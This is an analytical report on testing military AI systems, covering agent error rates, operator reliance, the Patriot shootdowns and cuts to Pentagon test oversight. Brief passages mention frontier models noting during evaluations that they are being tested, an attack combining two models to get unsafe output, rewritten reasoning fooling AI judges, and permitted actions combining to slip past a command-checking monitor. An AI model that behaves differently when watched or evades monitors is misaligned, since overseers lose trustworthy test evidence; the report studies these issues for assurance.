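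In a second scenario, a system helps a headquarters plan a campaign. A coordinating agent assigns supply, strike options and intelligence collection to three subagents, then combines their answers. Suppose the strike subagent assumes that the force moves on Tuesday and the supply subagent assumes that fuel arrives on Thursday. Each answer is sound on its own assumptions and would pass its own test, so the fault appears only in the combined plan. The human planners whose work the system replaces would probably have noticed the conflict when they talked to each other.

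The planning system also changes its priorities when the enemy moves or new intelligence arrives. Commanders want this, but a system that misread the commander's intent might make the same change. Testers therefore can't judge the change from the output alone and need to know what prompted it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that testing the parts of a system separately can mislead. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which two language models, attacked separately, complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. The attacker combined them deliberately to cause harm, so the figure does not predict how often a planning system would fail by accident.

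The paper makes a good argument that agents weaken all eight assumptions at once, but the case is still mostly an inference and can't show by how much. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that most of the relevant literature predates the deployment of agents. They used only public documents, almost all Western, so classified programmes or informal practice may already deal with some of the problems. They also don't report how many of the 240 practices depend on each assumption, so it is hard to judge how much of existing testing is affected. Several assumptions were already doubtful for the vehicle detector, whose results also go out of date when the enemy buys new vehicles.

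### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

The assumption about repeated trials has consequences that can be calculated. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to complete a task, gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and fails the task if it gets any step wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

A task made up of steps that each look very reliable therefore fails about four times in ten. For the task to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

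Real errors are not independent, and the result can be well above or below 60 per cent.

| How the errors occur | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Independently, at 1 per cent per step | 61% |
| Mostly in a few hard tasks, with the same average of 1 per cent | 86% |
| More often as the task goes on, with the rate rising from 1 to 3 per cent | 36% |
| Independently at 1 per cent, but the agent corrects half of them | 78% |

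In the second row, the agent succeeds at 99.9 per cent of steps in nine tasks out of ten, and at 90.9 per cent of steps in the tenth. It almost always fails the hard task, but few of the others fail because most of its errors occur in that one. An agent that searches reports might behave like this if one database is badly organised.

The third row reflects what Richard and colleagues describe as variation that accumulates along the trajectory. Small inaccuracies that do not count as failures can still affect later steps. Suppose the agent rounds a vehicle's position to the nearest kilometre at step 5, searches the wrong village at step 20, and by step 40 is reasoning about a convoy that doesn't exist. A test of step 40 alone, with accurate input, would not reveal the problem.

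The agent may also catch its own mistakes, as in the last row. For example, it might find that the position lies in a lake and go back to the original report. Testers who measured only the first attempt at each step would then underestimate the agent.

Testing complete tasks avoids having to guess which pattern applies, and it need not take more running time. By the zero-failure formula, showing 99.9 per cent reliability per step takes 2,995 independent steps without an error, or about 60 tasks' worth. Showing 95 per cent reliability for whole tasks takes 59 tasks without a failure. The tasks still have to be independent of one another, which they may not be if the agent remembers earlier ones. Testers could reset its memory before each task, but the results would then apply only to an agent whose memory is also reset before each task in use.

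### Claims that testing could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable". They think narrower claims are achievable if the methods behind them mature. They develop ten such claims as parts of an assurance case, covering every cluster except supervisability, which depends on research into how operators behave. Suppose the brigade acquires an agent that searches reports for sightings of the armed group and drafts a daily assessment of which roads are safe.

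Testers could start by limiting the mission, for example by claiming only that the agent drafts road assessments for one district, from four named databases, for an officer to check. This limit resembles the detector's operating envelope. The method comes from self-driving cars, whose developers declare the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle and then sample scenarios from that range. Testers can then report what share of the declared conditions they covered, which is impossible if the mission has no limits. The method works less well in war, because roads and weather are easier to describe in advance than an enemy who is trying to create situations outside the declared range.

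Testers need to judge the agent's whole sequence of steps as well as its final answer. Suppose the agent correctly says that a road is safe, but only by luck, because it relied on a report from last year. A test of final answers would count this as a success, although the same method could later send a convoy into an ambush. If the agent's software logs every step, testers can write a rule that the agent must check the date of each report before using it, and automatically apply that rule to thousands of logs. The rule works even if the wording of the agent's assessments varies from run to run.

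Some faults, such as a weak argument for preferring one report to another, are hard to express as a rule, so developers increasingly use another language model to judge them. In the first benchmark of such judges against expert opinion, no judge did well on every type of task. Judges' verdicts also change when testers reword the marking instructions without changing their meaning. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues reasonably recommend using judges to find runs that deserve a closer look, not to certify a system.

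Another approach is to enforce limits on what the agent can do by having a separate program check each command the agent sends to other software before it takes effect. For example, the program could block any request to move a drone across the border unless an officer has approved it. Of all the claims about an agent, the claim that it will stay within such limits is probably the one testers can support best. The checking program can consist of hand-written rules, which ordinary software testing can handle, and testers don't have to predict what the agent will try. But the program only blocks what its rules describe. An agent that may move any drone within the district could make ten permitted moves that together leave a convoy unwatched.

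Finally, testers can measure how much the results vary between runs. Suppose they give the agent 20 tasks once each and it succeeds at 16. It might succeed every time at those 16 tasks and never at the other four, or it might have an 80 per cent chance at each one. Either could produce the same score, so to tell them apart, testers need to run each task perhaps ten times with the same software, tools and starting memory. In the first case, the brigade can stop using the agent for the four kinds of task it can't do. In the second, the agent could fail at any task, but running it several times and comparing the answers might expose many of the errors.

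These measurements also provide a baseline for monitoring in service. If the agent normally consults six to nine reports per assessment and starts consulting two, something has probably changed even if the software has not. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the tested agent, with its original memory, and periodically give it the same work as the fielded agent. A growing difference between their answers would suggest that accumulated memory is changing the fielded agent's behaviour, and that the original test evidence may no longer apply.

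Frontier models, the most capable available, sometimes produce text during an evaluation saying that they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

Many of the supporting methods come from recent research papers, and nobody has validated them in military command and control. For now, a programme can use them to decide what evidence to collect, but it would be premature to treat them as an established test procedure.

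### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In early 2026, the reliability of frontier models became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company remove this restriction and another on domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, according to Good Morning America.

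Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such weapons might eventually be necessary for national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to control them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. The Pentagon's public case was mainly about who should decide how the models are used. It insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose, and said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. Good Morning America quotes Allen as saying that the Pentagon has no policy against developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but subjects them to additional technical and procedural scrutiny, which he considers effective.

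The two positions are less opposed than the argument suggested. The Pentagon could accept that today's models are too unreliable and still object to a supplier deciding that for it. It could also point out that reliability depends on the task and the conditions, so a general restriction treats a weapon that attacks warships in empty ocean the same as one that looks for armed pickups in a town.

But the evidence about testing better supports Anthropic's position. A model that chooses targets would need a very low rate of serious errors, and testers would struggle to demonstrate this even for a fixed system that does a single task. The scrutiny Allen describes also depends on test procedures, and the Pentagon's manual leaves out generative AI because the procedures for testing it are not yet mature.

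## Can testing show that operators will rely on the system correctly?

With most military AI systems, a person decides what to do with the output, and armed forces count on that person to catch the system's mistakes. The information that reaches the drone unit's commander depends on both the detector and the corporal, so testers have to test them together.

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, give the example of a system whose AI is 95 per cent reliable but whose operators struggle to correct its errors. It may do worse in practice than a system whose AI is 90 per cent reliable but whose operators work well with it. If operators catch a tenth of the first system's errors and seven-tenths of the second's, the first system and its operators will be right 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the second.

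### One detector, four operators

In the earlier test on 1,000 vehicles, the detector flagged 90 of the 100 military vehicles and 45 of the 900 civilian ones, so the operator saw 135 boxes. The reports that reach the commander depend on how the operator handles those boxes.

| What the operator does | Military vehicles reported | Civilian vehicles reported as military | Share of reports that are correct |
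|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every box | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Rejects a third of the boxes at random | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Rejects 80% of false boxes and 10% of correct ones | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Rejects 80% of false boxes and 50% of correct ones | 45 | 9 | 83% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row. The operator who rejects boxes at random loses a third of the correct ones without making the remaining reports any more accurate. The operator who rejects half the correct boxes protects as many civilians as the more discerning one, but leaves the commander unaware of more than half of the military vehicles. None of these operators finds the ten military vehicles that the detector missed.

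Testers can't work out the combined result by testing the detector and the corporal separately. Suppose the detector mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, and the corporal, working alone, mistakes 10 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misidentify 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles. But surplus army trucks in civilian use may well fool both. If every vehicle that fools the detector also fools the corporal, both will misidentify 5 per cent, ten times as many.

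### Relying too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. Its opposite, unjustified disuse, is rejecting an aid's advice despite good evidence that one should use it. Psychologists also call this algorithm aversion.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the corporal reports a farmer's truck because the detector put a box around it. In an error of omission, the corporal overlooks a tank because the detector did not put a box around it.

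Rejecting a system's correct output can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

One wrong decision does not prove bias. If the detector is right about 98 per cent of vehicles by day and the corporal alone is right about 90 per cent, accepting the detector's answer is usually sensible, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The corporal would show a sign of bias by accepting boxes just as readily at dusk, when the detector is right only 80 per cent of the time, or by ignoring a hay bale clearly visible on the truck. Trust is calibrated when operators rely on the system as much as its performance in the current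 conditions justifies, so testers have to observe operators in good and bad conditions.

### Measuring reliance

| Measure | How testers could apply it to the detector | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on correct advice | Count the correct boxes the corporal accepts | Someone who accepts everything gets a perfect score |
| Reliance on incorrect advice | Plant false boxes and count those the corporal accepts | Someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score |
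| Response time | Time each decision | A fast decision may show skill or inattention |
| Workload | Add a second drone, track eye movements, count missed errors | A busy exercise may still be easier than combat |
| Prediction | Ask beforehand whether the detector will find the truck | The corporal may know its limits but forget them under pressure |
| Questionnaire | Ask how far the corporal trusts the detector | Stated trust may not match behaviour |

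It helps to ask for the corporal's own answer before showing the detector's, because otherwise testers cannot tell whether a corporal who agrees with the detector relied on it or reached the same conclusion independently. But committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to change it, and operators in the field will usually see the detector's box straight away.

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing lists several measures, but some are poorly suited to judging whether operators will rely on a system correctly. It defines workload as how much work the system can handle, which does not cover the strain on the operator. Another measure is "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but a corporal can be confident in a bad detector. A more useful measure is the manual's requirement to test whether users recognise and react to unexpected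 behaviour, because testers can check it against what operators do.

Questionnaires are cheap, and testers often rely on them. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study of the Patriot air defence system, Hawley (2007) warns that operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". They can rate a screen as clear without realising that it hides information they need. Questionnaires are better for explaining behaviour that testers have already observed, such as why an operator accepted a particular false detection.

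The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that recorded participants' choices in realistic simulations involving lethal force. Earlier research had relied on surveys alone. The project's findings suggest that people may give an AI system's data no consideration, though most researchers assume they will give it at least some.

### What the experiments found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

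In about eight rounds in nine, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They also decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. But these rates alone cannot show who relied on the AI correctly, because participants who changed their answer may have been following correct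 advice.

Saying that the AI had been extensively tested also made people change their answers more often, but only by about 1.7 percentage points on average. It had less influence on people who distrusted AI in general. People who did best in practice changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the AI was described as tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still in testing.

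Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Result with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
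|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice much less often than civilians did, which is good news for armed forces, but it is less clear that military training caused the difference. Cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, but cadets may differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure. The civilians also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

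The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But the analysis includes 516 trials, about as many as had any AI advice (236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with advice in 44 per cent of them, which makes about 520). The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those. The 516 therefore seem to include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, and some cadets who kept a correct answer may have counted as rejecting good advice. This does not affect the number who switched to a wrong answer.

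The results also show that a general questionnaire reveals little about how people will rely on a system. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who would follow its advice.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is reasonable, but in this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right. An operator told that a detector is "extensively tested" could be misled in the same way. Telling the operator that the detector finds 90 per cent of trucks by day and 60 per cent at dusk would be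 more useful.

In October 2025, British and American scientists tested whether military medics would rely more on AI that reflected their own judgement and priorities, according to Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*. Greater willingness to rely on such a system would not by itself be a success, because medics may easily trust an AI that shares their mistakes and therefore will not correct them.

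In a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of them would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). In the next experiment, 97 per cent of the best AI system's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people took around 19 minutes to produce, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. These figures compare machines with people, so to find out whether the two work well together, testers would need to mix unworkable plans with good ones and count how many of each the staff approve.

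The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised civilian experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. If the corporal can accept a box with one tap but needs four to reject it, the screen's design will probably increase the number of false reports.

Results also vary greatly with the situation. In simulated life-or-death decisions, about two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds, although its advice was random and the researchers had warned them it could be wrong (UC Merced (2024), *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*). Testers therefore can't apply a rate from a published experiment to the corporal.

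Most of these experiments test one person at a time, but soldiers often work in crews. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before deciding. A test of individual pilots would not have shown that crews talked less.

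### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down the RAF Tornado mentioned earlier and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. American units made only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, and the other nine were against real ballistic missiles.

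The Patriot's software applied programmed criteria instead of a learned model, but its crews had much the same job as operators of an AI-enabled system. Over about 25 years, engineers had added automation until crews mostly supervised the machine. Earlier operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers assumed that crews would compensate, but according to Hawley, nobody tested that assumption.

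The conditions made false alarms especially dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and only nine ballistic missiles engaged. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real ones. Yet the operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The Board considered this design suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

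The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the loss of a Tornado to a Patriot missile. Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had trained mainly on generic threats, and little on identifying false alarms. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

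The crew's automation bias was at most one of several causes of the shootdown. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, and the battery had not loaded one set of identification codes and was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States. The crew followed the rules of engagement. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator's own bias from procedures that tell operators to trust a system too much, and the Patriot case looks more like the second. The RAF inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute, but Hawley put it at less than ten seconds, which would have let even a sceptical crew check very little.

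The US Army's inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's team then observed a unit preparing for a test of improved software in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent in the test. The testers nevertheless treated the crews' effect on performance as secondary and as something questionnaires could mostly cover.

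Poor training also makes test results hard to interpret. If a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft in a test, the cause may be the software, the screen or the crew's lack of practice. Developers had to produce plans for correcting faulty equipment, but the Army's independent evaluator believed it had no authority to make the commands responsible for training fix the training problems that tests revealed. In 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, still judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

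### Few operators, short tests

Helmer and colleagues want testers to count the operator as part of the system and to start testing with operators earlier. Many designs still rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers seldom check whether that happens or how often people override correct outputs. Early tests can be small. Five soldiers trying a prototype screen could show that rejecting a box takes too many taps, while the design is still easy to change.

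Measuring how often operators catch errors is harder. Helmer and colleagues say that for most systems, testers can recruit tens of participants at best. Suppose 20 soldiers each judge 50 false boxes, making 1,000 judgements in total. Some soldiers are consistently more careful than others, so each soldier's judgements are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, the earlier formula for clustered data gives an effective number of about 93 judgements. If the soldiers catch 80 per cent of the false boxes, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Giving the same 20 soldiers more boxes would barely reduce the margin.

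A good detector also makes too few mistakes for a short test. If only 2 per cent of its boxes are false, each soldier has to review 2,500 boxes to see 50 false ones. Testers can plant more errors so that 20 per cent of boxes are false and each soldier needs to review only 250. But soldiers who see that many mistakes will become suspicious and probably catch more of them than in the field.

Operators' behaviour may also change over months of use. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a detector might therefore help less than expected. If a detector makes ten errors in every 100 boxes and operators catch six, four get through. If a new version makes only five errors but operators have grown complacent and catch one, four still get through.

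Combat stress is even harder to reproduce. Testers can deprive soldiers of sleep, add radio noise and shorten deadlines, but the soldiers know that nobody will die if they make a mistake. Simulated operators are not a solution because, according to Helmer and colleagues, nobody can validate such simulations yet. Testing how well operators supervise an agentic system is harder too, since testers would have to plant errors in the middle of a long task as well as in the final answer.

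Test agencies can reduce some of these problems by continuing to measure reliance after fielding. Six months after receiving the detector, the brigade could give its operators recorded video with known false boxes during a training exercise. If the operators caught 80 per cent of the false boxes in the original test and now catch 50 per cent, the brigade would need to change the training or the screen, even if the software has not changed.

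## Who carries out the tests, and who checks them?

Four organisations produce or check the test evidence on an American weapon system, and each has a reason to prefer one result to another. For the vehicle detector, they would divide the work like this:

| Organisation | Work on the detector | Answers to | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Trains the model and tests it first | Its owners | Payment and further orders depend on good results |
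| Programme office | Writes the contract and arranges developmental tests | The service's acquisition chiefs | Wants to deliver on time and within budget |
| Service test agency | Flies the operational test with the brigade's soldiers | The service's leaders | Those leaders may want the system soon |
| Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Oversees operational and live fire testing, and reports on it | The Secretary of Defense and Congress | Loses little if a system is late, so may ask for too much testing |

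A test can be biased even when its results are reported honestly. The detector finds fewer trucks at dusk than by day, so a test agency that flies mostly by day would report a higher average detection rate than one that flies half its missions at dusk. A general who wants the detector soon therefore has a reason to favour daytime flights. In Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, points out that the military personnel who run the tests "ultimately answer to the service".

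Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because of failures that the services' own testing had not prevented. Troops in Vietnam had received M16 rifles with known ammunition and jamming problems, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The Senate voted for the office by 91 to 5, according to an August 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth from two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In 1986 Congress added live fire testing to the office's duties, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

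The law requires DOT&E to oversee operational testing of programmes above certain cost thresholds, and of any others the director or the Secretary of Defense designates as major. Cost is a reasonable guide to which ships and aircraft need this oversight, but a poor one for AI. The vehicle detector is software on a small drone, and would probably fall far below the thresholds. Yet a service could copy it onto thousands of drones at almost no cost, and every copy would make the same mistakes. Unless the director or the Secretary designated the detector as major, the service that wants it would also be the highest authority judging its tests.

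### What vendors let testers see

Independent testers still depend on the vendor for access to the model and its data.

| What testers receive | What they can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The finished drone | How often it finds vehicles on test flights | Whether a miss comes from the model, the camera or the radio link |
| The model as a sealed program that accepts images | Recall and precision on thousands of their own images | Whether those images are too similar to the training data |
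| The training images and labels as well | Wrong labels, missing conditions, signs of poisoning | How an attacker who knew the parameters could fool the model |
| The parameters and training software as well | The strongest attacks, and the effect of retraining | How the model behaves in conditions nobody has thought of |

Access also affects how long testing takes. Suppose testers have only the drone and can arrange ten independent sightings of trucks a day. They would need 30 days of flying to reach the 299 successes that support a claim of 99 per cent reliability. With the sealed program and an archive of labelled pictures from other flights, they could run 299 trials in an afternoon. They would still need some flights to check the camera and the link.

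Vendors have a fair reason to refuse government testers access to a model's parameters. The parameters are most of what the company sells, and a leak could give them to a competitor. The contract can allow for this, for example by letting testers work on the vendor's own computers, but the programme office has to negotiate that before it signs, because the vendor has little reason to agree afterwards.

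The Air Force told GAO in a survey that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO also found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI, including useful contract terms on data rights and testing, because their policies did not require officials to collect those lessons. A programme office buying a detector might therefore accept terms that have already caused problems for another office.

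### The 2025 cuts to the independent office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office later regained some posts. The figures below come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026).

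| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other units | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The row for other units is the total minus the listed areas. Most of those 37 posts presumably belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies (Military Times, 2026). The vehicle detector is equipment for a ground brigade, so it would probably fall to the land warfare staff, which shrank from 19 posts to five.

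The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. As a rough measure of workload, there were 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts, 5.8 when posts were fewest and 3.8 by January 2026. The load on each action officer, the official who assesses individual programmes, was higher because the posts include administrative staff, although the figures leave out military staff.

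Not every removal from the list was a loss of oversight, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. DOT&E removed others because it decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reports a different drop, from 251 programmes to 152, because it counts only those whose operational testing the office oversees. Its *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* lists the Next Generation Squad Weapon, the Army's new rifle, among the programmes dropped from operational test oversight. Problems with an earlier Army rifle, the M16, were one of the reasons Congress created the office.

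Action officers told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the unfamiliar fields. When the support contract ended, they also lost access for about two months to the Pentagon's central collection of test data, which a nonprofit contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages. Losing secure rooms made classified work harder. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general. Their replacements rank lower, so they may find it harder to tell a general that a test was inadequate.

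This evidence comes largely from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. GAO identified a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened. This is weak reassurance so soon after the cuts, because faults in a fielded system can take years to appear and DOT&E is the office that would normally have documented them. Congress had also asked DOT&E to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of passing the 2026 appropriations act, but DOT&E had not done so by May 2026.

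### Fifteen of about 110 rapid programmes

The middle tier of acquisition speeds up prototyping and early fielding by skipping many of the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

The 110 include many kinds of weapons, and some are doubtless too simple or too early in development to need the office's attention. The low share matters more if the services can choose which route a programme takes. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the rapid route to avoid the operational and live fire tests that the law requires of major programmes. They were describing a risk and did not report that anyone had done this, but a programme manager with a doubtful system would have an incentive to choose the rapid route, because it could save time and avoid an embarrassing public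 result.

GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes. Alternatively, programmes could be selected for oversight by the harm they could cause rather than by their cost or acquisition route. Oversight would then cover even an inexpensive detector if its output could lead to a strike, but not software that sorts maintenance records.

### The withdrawn reports

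DOT&E sends Congress an annual report on major weapons. Anyone could read the reports from 2000 onward on its website until 30 July 2026, when the office removed the links. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says the director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to military staff, officials and some contractors after a background check.

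In their August letter, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports immediately and to explain the decision by 26 August. They cited a law that requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of each annual report without controls on its distribution. POGO cites a second law, which requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must submit to Congress. The office does not appear to have restored the links, although the last clear account of their status dates from the end of August.

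The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This is a serious worry. One sentence about a radar's trouble in rain may reveal little, but 25 years of such sentences could reveal a lot when matched with photographs and contract notices, and AI makes the matching easy. But removing the links was a poor remedy. POGO found on 17 August that the old files still opened for anyone who had their addresses, and it has published links to copies. A foreign intelligence service could easily have saved them years ago. The Pentagon's argument is stronger for reports it has not yet published, and a defence official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether those would be public.

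Readers may also have lost less than it seems. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional and GAO budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already become much less informative than under earlier directors. An attempt to restrict them during the Biden administration ended after public criticism. The reports were still among the few places where an outsider could check a contractor's claims about its weapon against an official test. Members of Congress can still receive them, but outside experts can no longer easily help members interpret the results, and the civilians whom the weapons may endanger have even less information.

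### What GAO learned from ten AI projects

No comparable series of public test reports covers the Pentagon's AI projects, so GAO's survey is one of the few outside accounts of how officials manage them. Between June and August 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including all the main services, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each.

It asked, among other things, about the six "Responsible AI tenets" in a 2021 memorandum from a deputy secretary of defense. The tenets cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring in use, and are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that the memorandum was something the department "has signaled that should be implemented".

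| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after fielding? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body, or has work on one begun? | Nine said yes |
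| Does guidance set up oversight activities, or has work on them begun? | Seven said yes |

The first answer is worrying for testers, because they generally test what the requirements contain. If a detector's requirements do not mention monitoring or the ability to switch it off, a programme can pass all its tests without either. The four offices that said they had not identified risks may be a greater concern than those that had, which may simply have looked harder. Some projects were at an early stage, when officials could reasonably be unsure about monitoring.

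EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports GAO's caution that ten projects cannot show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. If GAO had drawn the ten at random, a problem found in four of them could affect anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent of all projects, at 95 per cent confidence. The sample was not random, so even that range does not strictly apply. Even a random sample of ten would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing a problem that affects 5 per cent of projects.

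Ten answers can show that a problem exists. Officials from at least four projects said they had no requirement that matched the tenets, and officials from three could not say whether anyone would monitor the outputs. Favourable answers are weaker evidence, because GAO was asking officials about their own work, and an oversight body set out in guidance may rarely meet.

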